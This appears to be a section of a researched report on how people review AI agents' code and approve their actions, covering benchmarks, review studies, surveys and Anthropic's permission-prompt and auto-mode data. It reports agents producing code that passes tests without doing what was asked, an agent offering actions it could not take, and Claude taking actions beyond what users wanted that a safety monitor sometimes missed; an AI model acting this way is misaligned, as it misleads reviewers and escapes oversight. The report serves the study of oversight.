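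*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing the findings of both audits but not its verdict on each task, which keeps outsiders from recomputing the scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how people checked the benchmark and what they removed. The same request makes sense inside a company, where an approver who sees "all 412 tests passed" could ask who wrote the tests and whether anyone deleted or changed any of them in the same pull request.

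### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

FrontierCode tries to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and write the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. Blockers can concern correctness, speed or edits to unrelated files. Other criteria, such as readability, only affect the score. Tests and scripts check the criteria they can, and a language model judges the rest against the developers' instructions.

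Lu and colleagues give an example of code that produces the right output but doesn't fully do what was asked. The task was to create one function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The text on the screen is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

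The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October with larger tasks, more blockers and more emphasis on unstated requirements that a careful developer would infer, such as fixing the same bug where it also occurs in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one. Grok 4.7 fell much further, from 47.6% to 28.6%. The highest score by early November was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Franzen (2026) reports these scores from Anthropic's launch comparison in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and notes that Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon.

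The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all scores up to 100% depending on the other criteria, so the share that clears every blocker is at least 49.1% and probably higher. The tasks are also deliberately hard and the instructions short, so the score is a poor guide to how often a routine change to the shop's website would be good enough.

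Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers but also prevents outsiders from auditing the tests as OpenAI's engineers did. Epoch AI's page on the previous version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, carries the label "Not enough info".

Code can still be wrong after a maintainer has merged it. When Cognition audited its tasks, it frequently found subtle edge cases in solutions already merged by the projects. Its reference solution now differs from the merged one in 80% of the tasks. In one case, an agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project after a person confirmed it.

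## What reviewers check before they approve

When the tests miss a fault, the reviewer is supposed to catch it. In the shop's case, that means noticing that the agent read "over $50" as "$50 or more", or remembering that the warehouse prints its labels as soon as a customer pays. Evidence of what reviewers do comes from developer surveys, a few eye-tracking experiments, and repository records, which are incomplete. Reviewers generally seem more careful in the surveys than in the records.

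Even when people wrote nearly all code, review mostly improved code that already worked. In 2014, Beller and colleagues classified the changes that developers made to open-source code as a result of review. According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), most of those changes concerned maintainability, such as structure and documentation, and 15% concerned what the code did. That low share doesn't prove that reviewers are bad at finding bugs, because authors and tests may have removed most of them beforehand. Correcting one payment error can also matter more than improving fifty variable names. Still, review has seldom led to such corrections, so a team that relies on it mainly to find faults may be expecting too much of it.

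### Who reviews an agent's pull request

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the reviewed pull requests, 59% had comments only from AI reviewers, 31% from both people and AI reviewers, and 10% only from people. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

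That figure could underestimate how often someone read the code, because the study counts comments. If a maintainer studied every line and then clicked "approve" without writing anything, the study would record no review. The figure could also be an overestimate, because the "human review" category includes comments as thin as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), "thanks" and reminders to rerun the tests. Duma and colleagues tried to separate these from real criticism, but gave up because the people labelling the comments disagreed too often.

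The 61% also depends on where agents work. Some of the projects had pull requests by people in the sample as well, which allows a fairer comparison:

| In the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With any comment by a person | 30% | 31% |
| Of those reviewed: by people only | 8% | 25% |
| Of those reviewed: by people and AI | 34% | 22% |
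| Of those reviewed: by AI only | 58% | 53% |

In these projects, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review. The figure works out to 74% for all the other projects combined. The project therefore predicts whether a change gets reviewed much better than the kind of author does.

People commented on agents' changes about as often as on each other's, but they were much less likely to be the only reviewers of agents' changes. An AI reviewer has usually commented on an agent's change too, and a person may have read those comments before forming an opinion. The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain some of the differences.

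*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts formal reviews in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. GitHub records an approval as a formal review even when it comes without a comment. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Reviewers in these repositories also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than before, on both kinds of pull request. Attention can therefore fall while the approval rate stays steady, although fewer comments might also mean that there was less to criticise.

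### What people write in their comments

People sometimes comment on a change to instruct an AI tool rather than to judge the code, as in "@coderabbit fix lint failure". In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, such instructions made up 26% of people's comments on agents' changes and under 2% of their comments on changes written by people. Some of these instructions no doubt followed a careful reading, but a reviewer can also paste an error message into a comment and ask the agent to fix it.

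*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests attract more comments than people's do, and suggests that reviewers engage with them more actively. But in Duma's comparison, AI reviewers wrote 72% of the comments on agents' changes, compared with 56% on people's. A higher comment count is weak evidence of human attention if it includes those comments and instructions to agents. By contrast, a study by Khelifi and colleagues, described in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. The typical pull request had no comments on any line of code, whether an agent or a person wrote it. When people did intervene in an agent's work, they mostly supplied guidance, such as the project's conventions or background that the agent lacked.

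*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of review comments, with 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. A person opened the discussion of an agent's code in only 6,519 of these. In more than half, an AI reviewer commented on code written by a person, partly because the researchers chose projects that used AI reviewers heavily.

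About half of human reviewers' opening comments suggested improvements to code that was not faulty, whether a person or an agent had written it. The clearest difference was that reviewers asked fewer questions to understand agents' code. Such questions, like why a change removes something, made up 17% of their comments on agents' code and 31% of those on human-written code. With agents' code, reviewers more often just said what to change, without asking anything or naming a problem (33% against 12% for human-written code).

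Telling an agent to change its code is quicker than asking about it, and the agent's explanation may be no more reliable than the code. But a question like "why does this apply at exactly $50?" can expose a misunderstanding that a request for a tidier function would leave in place.

Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer, at about two comments instead of 1.76. Not all of the extra length was scrutiny. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some edits into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't. The reviewer wished it would mention such limits before offering.

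*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) seems to contradict both Zhong's results and the older baseline. It sorts 19,007 review comments on agents' pull requests by theme. Functional correctness, logic and features make up the largest theme, at 38.5%, while style accounts for 10.3% and security for 2.9%. These figures don't establish that reviewers have turned from tidiness to behaviour, because the categories are not comparable with those in the earlier work. The functional theme includes requests about new features, and the paper counts comments, whereas Beller and colleagues counted the changes that resulted. If the sample includes comments by AI reviewers, they would also push the functional share up even if people's habits had stayed the same, since about 40% of such comments in Zhong's data concerned defects.

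### How often a review changes the code

Most agent-written changes that get merged show no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes 364 merged pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. They saw neither in 288 of them (79%). Feedback led to further work in 28, a reviewer edited the code in another 28, and the record was unclear in the remaining 20.

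Human involvement varied widely by tool. Of the merged pull requests, 29 of 49 from Copilot showed one of the two kinds of involvement, compared with 25 of 107 from Devin and 1 of 167 from Codex. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that Codex may get simpler and better-defined tasks. Codex users may also make corrections in a private session before they open the pull request, which a study of public records would miss.

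People's code is also often merged without revisions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which studied work done with Anthropic's Claude Code, found that 54.9% of merged agent pull requests went in exactly as first submitted, compared with 58.5% of people's. The amount of revision did not differ significantly either. The agent figure is lower than 79% at least partly because this study counted any edit between submission and merge, including edits nobody requested in review.

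Fixes for functional bugs were the most common kind of revision. They appeared in 102 of the 214 agent pull requests that changed, or about a fifth of all 475 merged. These bugs were found after the agent had presented the work as ready, though a failing test may have caught them rather than a reviewer.

Reviewers also delete code that the agent didn't need to write. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, point out that reviewers have to read such code before they can decide to remove it. They built a model that predicts which functions reviewers will delete. Given one function that reviewers deleted and one that they kept, it ranks the deleted one as more likely to be deleted about 87% of the time. A reviewer could use this ranking to trim a bloated change before reading it closely. The ranking would not help much with a short function that does the wrong thing.

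In Zhong's data, 47.6% of people's comments on human-written code led directly to a related change, compared with 17.5% on agents' code. The second figure leaves out the two-thirds of conversations in which the agent replied and the discussion went on, so the gap doesn't show that review has lost most of its effect. Among conversations that ended with the person's first round of comments, about half led to a change, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The difference between human and AI reviewers is clearer. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code edits that people proposed and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers proposed, and the adopted AI suggestions added more length and complexity.

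### What reviewers say they check

Reviewers don't comment on everything they read or run, so researchers have also asked developers directly. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Asked how they review agents' code, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% that they inspected the changed lines, and 53% that they tried to understand the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%).

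Comparing the output with the requirements is the best way to catch the $50 mistake, so it is good that it came first. It is more worrying that only 56% listed reading the changed lines among their methods. A developer can compare a feature with its requirements just by trying it out, which would show that the address form works but not how the code handles a failed payment.

Of the developers, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, but those who did were not significantly less likely than the rest to approve an agent's actions without much scrutiny. Only 7% treated a pull request with a lot of AI-written code much like any other, and 57% paid more attention to whether it was needlessly large or complex. Fifty-five percent found large changes across several files hard to review, 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line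 review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions twice, once about pull requests written by people and once about those generated mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code, 28% about the same and 11% less.

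| What respondents said | Code by people | Code by AI |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is what settles approval | 29% | 55% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what settles it | 41% | 24% |
| I run or inspect the tests for difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
| I ask for clarification | 71% | 50% |
| I rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11% | 21% |
| I block approval if a doubt remains | 19% | 44% |
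| I approve and note the doubt | 20% | 6% |

More respondents used the tests on AI-written code, but fewer accepted them as sufficient. This is reasonable when the agent may also have written the tests and repeated its mistake in them.

Respondents reported using about three checks on average for both human-written and AI-written code, but they used different checks and divided their time differently. Understanding the intent from the description ranked first of eight activities by time spent for human-written code but fourth for AI-written code, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking the tests and reading the surrounding code. Running the code ranked higher for AI-written code. Respondents were also more likely to stop a review of AI-written code because nobody clearly owned the change.

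Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what made AI-written code harder to approve, 158 said it was harder. The most common reason, which 41% of them gave, was that the code missed something about the project that its author should have known.

### Where reviewers look

Khojah and colleagues tested whether knowing that AI wrote the code changes how people read it. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files, averaging 77 lines, while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and showed the prompt supposedly used, but people had written all the code before such tools existed. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage marked as AI-written and others saw it unmarked, which separated the label's effect from that of the code itself.

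Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. The widely quoted 60% increase, about 15 seconds, comes from a single 25-line passage. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on a more complicated six-line passage and made little difference on very short passages.

Khojah and colleagues judged thoroughness by measuring how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated, but the label did not change the length of the jumps, so by this measure they did not read it more closely. The extra time could still be useful if they spent it rereading difficult lines. The paper cites an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. Khojah and colleagues also planted faults in their own files but did not score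 whether anyone found them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra seconds helped.

In interviews, 20 of the 32 reviewers said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for clumsy style, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. Two reviewers on the same team could therefore approve the same change after checking different things, and their approvals would not show the difference.

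Fourteen participants used the prompt. Some read it first to learn what the code was for, and others went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Going back and forth is an easy way to catch a misread request, provided the prompt is right. A team can encourage this by attaching the prompt to the pull request, which many tools do not do by default.

Unlike in ordinary review, participants had no tests to consult, and the files stood alone, so nobody could check how they affected the rest of a system. The lack of tests matters because reviewers in a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues, also cited by Khojah's team, shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed that a machine had produced a patch.

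### Why reviewers' accounts may flatter them

Rahman's respondents describe a stricter standard for AI-written code, but Duma and colleagues found that people commented on agents' changes no more often than on other people's. These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Reviewers who run the code on their own machines leave no trace of it on GitHub. Studies of merged pull requests leave out the ones that reviewers blocked, where a stricter standard would show most. And people who volunteer for a long questionnaire about code review may care about it more than the average maintainer.

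The survey and the records agree on one point, that reviewers ask fewer questions about AI-written code. The share of respondents who say they ask for clarification drops from 71% for people's code to 50% for AI-written code, and Zhong and colleagues found a similar drop in the questions reviewers actually wrote. The survey answer is also easier to believe because admitting to fewer questions is not especially flattering.

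Other answers deserve more suspicion. Developers know they are supposed to be careful with AI-written code, and many work under company policies that say so. Rahman's questionnaire presented AI-written and human-written code side by side, which invites respondents to state a difference, and about half chose the option of applying "stricter scrutiny" to AI-written code. Respondents could have answered that they treated both alike, but Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember or give the respectable answer. In the eye-tracking study, where participants' accounts could be compared directly with their behaviour, many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they had looked at it for longer.

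A reviewer can also describe their reviews as careful and still sometimes approve code they do not fully understand. In Wu's survey, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, and 50% agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Someone told that a colleague carefully reviewed a change should therefore ask what the colleague compared it with or ran, and whether any part remained unclear.

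Rahman's paper describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues measured which proposed code revisions 385 developers accepted, rather than asking for their opinions. Some revisions were correct and some were not, and the experiment varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. The label had no statistically supported effect on what the developers accepted. Complexity did have an effect, with developers accepting more of the incorrect revisions as the code became more complex.

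## Why people approve what they have not examined

Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. Some of this is carelessness, but experiments and company records suggest other causes, most of which also affect careful people. The remedy depends on the cause, so a reviewer who can't follow the code needs different help from one who has thirty pull requests waiting.

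### Fatigue from repeated requests

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, has normally asked for approval before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic now also offers auto mode, in which a second model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In August 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans, and published an experiment in support of the change.

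Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

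Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline, but not why most testers who saw the command early approved it, before they had had much time to tire. Some may have been in the habit of approving prompts at work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed it could do no damage in a test environment.

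Even the fall may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who got through many prompts tended to see it late, the late group would have included more people who click quickly.

Anthropic makes the automated check that did so well in this test, and it published the result to justify switching customers to that check. The testers also had nothing at stake, and developers whose own work is at risk might look more carefully. The testers were judging commands rather than code. A pull request shows the reviewer every changed line and can wait until the next day, so the 13.6% is not an estimate of the share of bugs that code reviewers catch.

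The 89% should be read alongside the share of ordinary actions the check blocks, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In an earlier evaluation, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's internal use, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but this advice is sound only if they review them more carefully than most of these testers did.

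Records of real use are consistent with fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they have something to object to. The comparison exaggerates the difference in attention, though, because a plan gives people more to disagree with. They may prefer another approach, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

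As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A team that adds more prompts for safety may therefore end up reviewing fewer actions.

### Care for the code but not for the actions

Suppose the online shop's agent is fixing the address form and asks to read a file that contains the shop's password for its payment provider. The developer approves without looking, then spends an hour reviewing the finished diff. The diff shows a correct address form but not that the agent read the password, because reading a file doesn't change the code. The review therefore can't make up for the careless approval.

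Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who described themselves as careful reviewers of most or all of the code, 61% often let at least one of these types through without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out that careful code reviewers are also considerably more careful about actions.

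Because that result covers "at least one" type of action, a developer who often approved one type without close review counts the same as a developer who did so for seven. For individual types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Respondents were thus somewhat more careful where a mistake could expose a secret. But one in five is still a lot, particularly because an agent with internet access could then send the secrets elsewhere.

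Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. It could equally be that people who like to look at details do so everywhere. Developers who consulted documentation, however, more often approved requests to read sensitive files without close review.

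Respondents who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. A survey like this can't establish why, but it gives little support to the hope that a training course on past incidents would fix the problem.

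Developers who gave their agents more independence also approved requests without close review more often, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

These answers are self-reported, and "often" and "close review" may mean different things to different respondents. But people seldom exaggerate their own inattention, so the true shares may be higher.

### Code that is hard to follow

Even a rested, attentive reviewer who is looking in the right place can approve a fault because the code is too complicated to judge. In the experiment described earlier, the 385 developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex, which suggests that complexity is a cause. Each revision was an exact edit of the kind people can accept with one click on review sites such as GitHub.

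In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had expected complexity to make reviewers rely more on rules of thumb and whatever suggestion was at hand. The result is close to automation bias, except that complexity did not clearly matter more when the edit was labelled as an AI's than when it was labelled as a person's.

Earlier experiments on such labels, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In another with 28 students, those who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it. Both experiments were much smaller than Singh's and measured different things, so a label may help in some tasks. On present evidence, a team that wants fewer wrong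 approvals has better reason to ask for simpler changes than to mark which ones an AI wrote.

Even well-intentioned reviewers may not understand a complex change. They can ask questions, spend longer on it, reject it, or rely on something else, such as passing tests or the agent's own summary. Relying on something else is the quickest option, and it usually turns out fine.

### More code than there is time to read

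Kun Chen, the engineer who ships around 40 pull requests a day, would produce 8,000 changed lines a day if each request averaged 200. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 27 hours, or more than three working days, to read them.

The 300 lines an hour is an assumption, and probably too high for careful reading. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) found from programmers' training records that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective rate. At 200 an hour, the 8,000 lines would take 40 hours, and a reviewer with only two hours would have to read more than a line a second to finish.

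Few engineers produce that much, but ordinary teams have the same problem on a smaller scale. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code. In a 40-hour week that is 2.8 hours, enough to review 840 lines at the same speed. The paper also reports that over a year at Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% and lines per human-landed change rose by 106%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines.

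The best company data suggest that many firms did something other than let reviewers skim. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI agents at different times, the two economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet done so. This method assumes that, without the agents, both groups would have changed in similar ways.

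The November 2026 update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, it puts the effects of adopting agents at these levels:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
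| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Resolved tasks | +13.7% (borderline) |

The reviewers took longer and commented more, which suggests they had not given up reading. Firms also moved labour from coding to review. Review labour grew about as much as the number of lines, so on average each line received roughly as much review labour as before. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the growing volume of code by rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

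Not everyone finds this evidence conclusive. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably better organised than most. A count of bug reports also doesn't measure failures in live systems, and activity records can't distinguish an hour spent reading from an hour with the page open in another window. The longer comment threads are harder to dismiss, but they conflict with the earlier finding that comments per thousand lines had fallen in the public repositories of AI organisations. This may be because public projects often depend on volunteers, while a firm can order its staff to review more.

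Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between code and finished software among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Three generations of AI tools together raised commits (saved changes) by 180% but releases by only 30%. They attribute this to human bottlenecks. Review may be one of them, though some of the extra commits may also have been too small or too poor to lead to a release.

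Reviewers rate their own understanding lower than the Jellyfish records might suggest. The publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports that 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

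CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits if human reviewers appear overstretched. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that nobody can read so much code line by line and do the rest of their job, "so people skim". Still, the answers are compatible with Chen and Stratton's results. A reviewer can spend more hours, leave more comments and still not understand everything, particularly if the changes are larger, as 67% of the respondents said they were.

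Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. In the Jellyfish data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a newcomer takes time to learn it. Meanwhile, managers have a growing reason to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff fears that companies will respond by making review look faster, for example by rewarding a short time to merge. Time to approval falls whether reviewers have better tools or have stopped reading, so a manager who watches only that number cannot tell which has happened.

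### Faults that seldom appear

People are more likely to miss something if they rarely come across it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

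When targets were rare, the volunteers often gave up in less time than it usually took to find one, even though the pictures were no harder. Someone who almost never finds a target learns that "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, and so stops looking sooner.

Reviewing an agent's requests and code changes is similar. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a developer may approve commands for weeks without seeing a dangerous one, and every quick approval that causes no trouble makes the next one feel safer. Developers learn little from their mistakes, because a bad change may not cause trouble for months, and even then people may never trace the trouble back to it.

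The rarity of harmful requests may also explain the decline in Anthropic's experiment. By the fiftieth prompt, the testers were more tired and had seen a long run of harmless requests. The experiment can't separate these two possible causes, which need different remedies. A break helps with tiredness, but the developer returns still expecting the next request to be harmless. Occasionally showing reviewers a planted fault might change that expectation.

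How strongly the rarity of faults affects code reviewers is uncertain, because their task differs from the volunteers'. The volunteers knew what a tool looked like and spent seconds on each picture, whereas a reviewer doesn't know what form a fault will take and can reread a passage.

If it does affect reviewers, better agents will make them less effective, because there will be fewer faults to find. That would not necessarily make the software worse, because reviewers could miss a larger share of the faults but fewer in total. In 1,000 of the pictures, a 7% miss rate with 500 tools leaves 35 unfound, while a 30% miss rate with 10 tools leaves 3. The higher miss rate becomes a problem if the few remaining faults are the most damaging ones, or if a team keeps relying on a catch rate that it measured when faults were common.

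### When approving almost everything is right

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. This weakens the argument considerably, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. Anna reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. Ben refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of the requests, but Anna approves no harmful ones and Ben approves about 29. If only one request had been harmful, a developer with a 97% approval rate would have refused at least 29 harmless ones, which would not suggest good judgment either.

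Approving without reading can be reasonable. If reading a request takes 20 seconds and one in 1,000 is harmful, a developer will spend about five and a half hours reading for each harmful request. That is a poor use of time if the harm is a deleted scratch file that takes a minute to restore, but worthwhile if it is the loss of every customer's order history. It therefore makes sense to stop asking about the scratch files, which would also reduce fatigue from frequent prompts.

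The tester experiment avoids the ambiguity of approval rates because Anthropic knew that all 1,053 commands were dangerous, so every approval was a mistake. It does not measure how often such mistakes happen in practice, which also depends on how often agents propose something dangerous. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and developers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would approve about 86 dangerous requests in every 100,000. If only one request in 100,000 is dangerous, they would approve fewer than one in every 100,000 on average.

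Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The 6.3% also can't be applied to all sessions, since most are never flagged. But it is some evidence that people let harmful actions through in their own projects as well as in a study where nothing was at stake.

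A team that approves 98% of pull requests may likewise have either excellent agents or inattentive reviewers. A quota of refusals would not help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good code.

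## How to search a generated change for unintended consequences

A reviewer can ask whether a change does what the developer asked for, and what else it does. Running the tests and trying out the feature mostly answer the first question. The shop's address form can save a new address correctly while parcels still go to the old one, and METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches because they broke other code. Code that works can also be insecure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the AI-generated server programs that worked correctly.

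Reviewers have practical reasons to skip the search for unintended effects. They can finish checking that a form saves an address, but there is always one more file the change might have affected, and no test shows when the search is complete. If a reviewer finds a fault before release, other people notice the delay but not the harm the fault would have caused.

Writing code by hand used to force programmers to do some of this search. Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers usually can't get a change to unfamiliar code working until they understand that code. When an agent's change passes its tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and may wrongly believe they do. Spinellis advises reviewers to be more vigilant, but experiments suggest that telling them what to look for helps more.

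### People find what they are told to look for

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code had two security flaws. After a database error it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be weak. The researchers told everyone to assume that the tests passed. Some participants got no further guidance, while the rest were told that the researchers were interested in security. Two of the groups also received a checklist.

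| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its count is 28 of 41, which is 68%. Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, although groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. More than half of those who knew to look for security problems still missed the logged password. Some said they had overlooked it, and others said they did not know enough to recognise it.

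In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants reviewed code with one of two flaws. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker enter database commands through an input field. The other was a missing check for negative amounts, which a user could exploit. Without a prompt, 52 of 80 participants found the SQL injection and 14 of 66 found the missing check. The researchers then revealed that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the missing check.

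Everyone received the warning, so the second look alone could explain part of the gain. However, the code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 participants had missed, and nobody reported it on the second look. Looking for one kind of fault may therefore cause a reviewer to miss others. The instruction probably also has to be explicit. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which a review comment pointing out one bug did not steer reviewers towards similar bugs.

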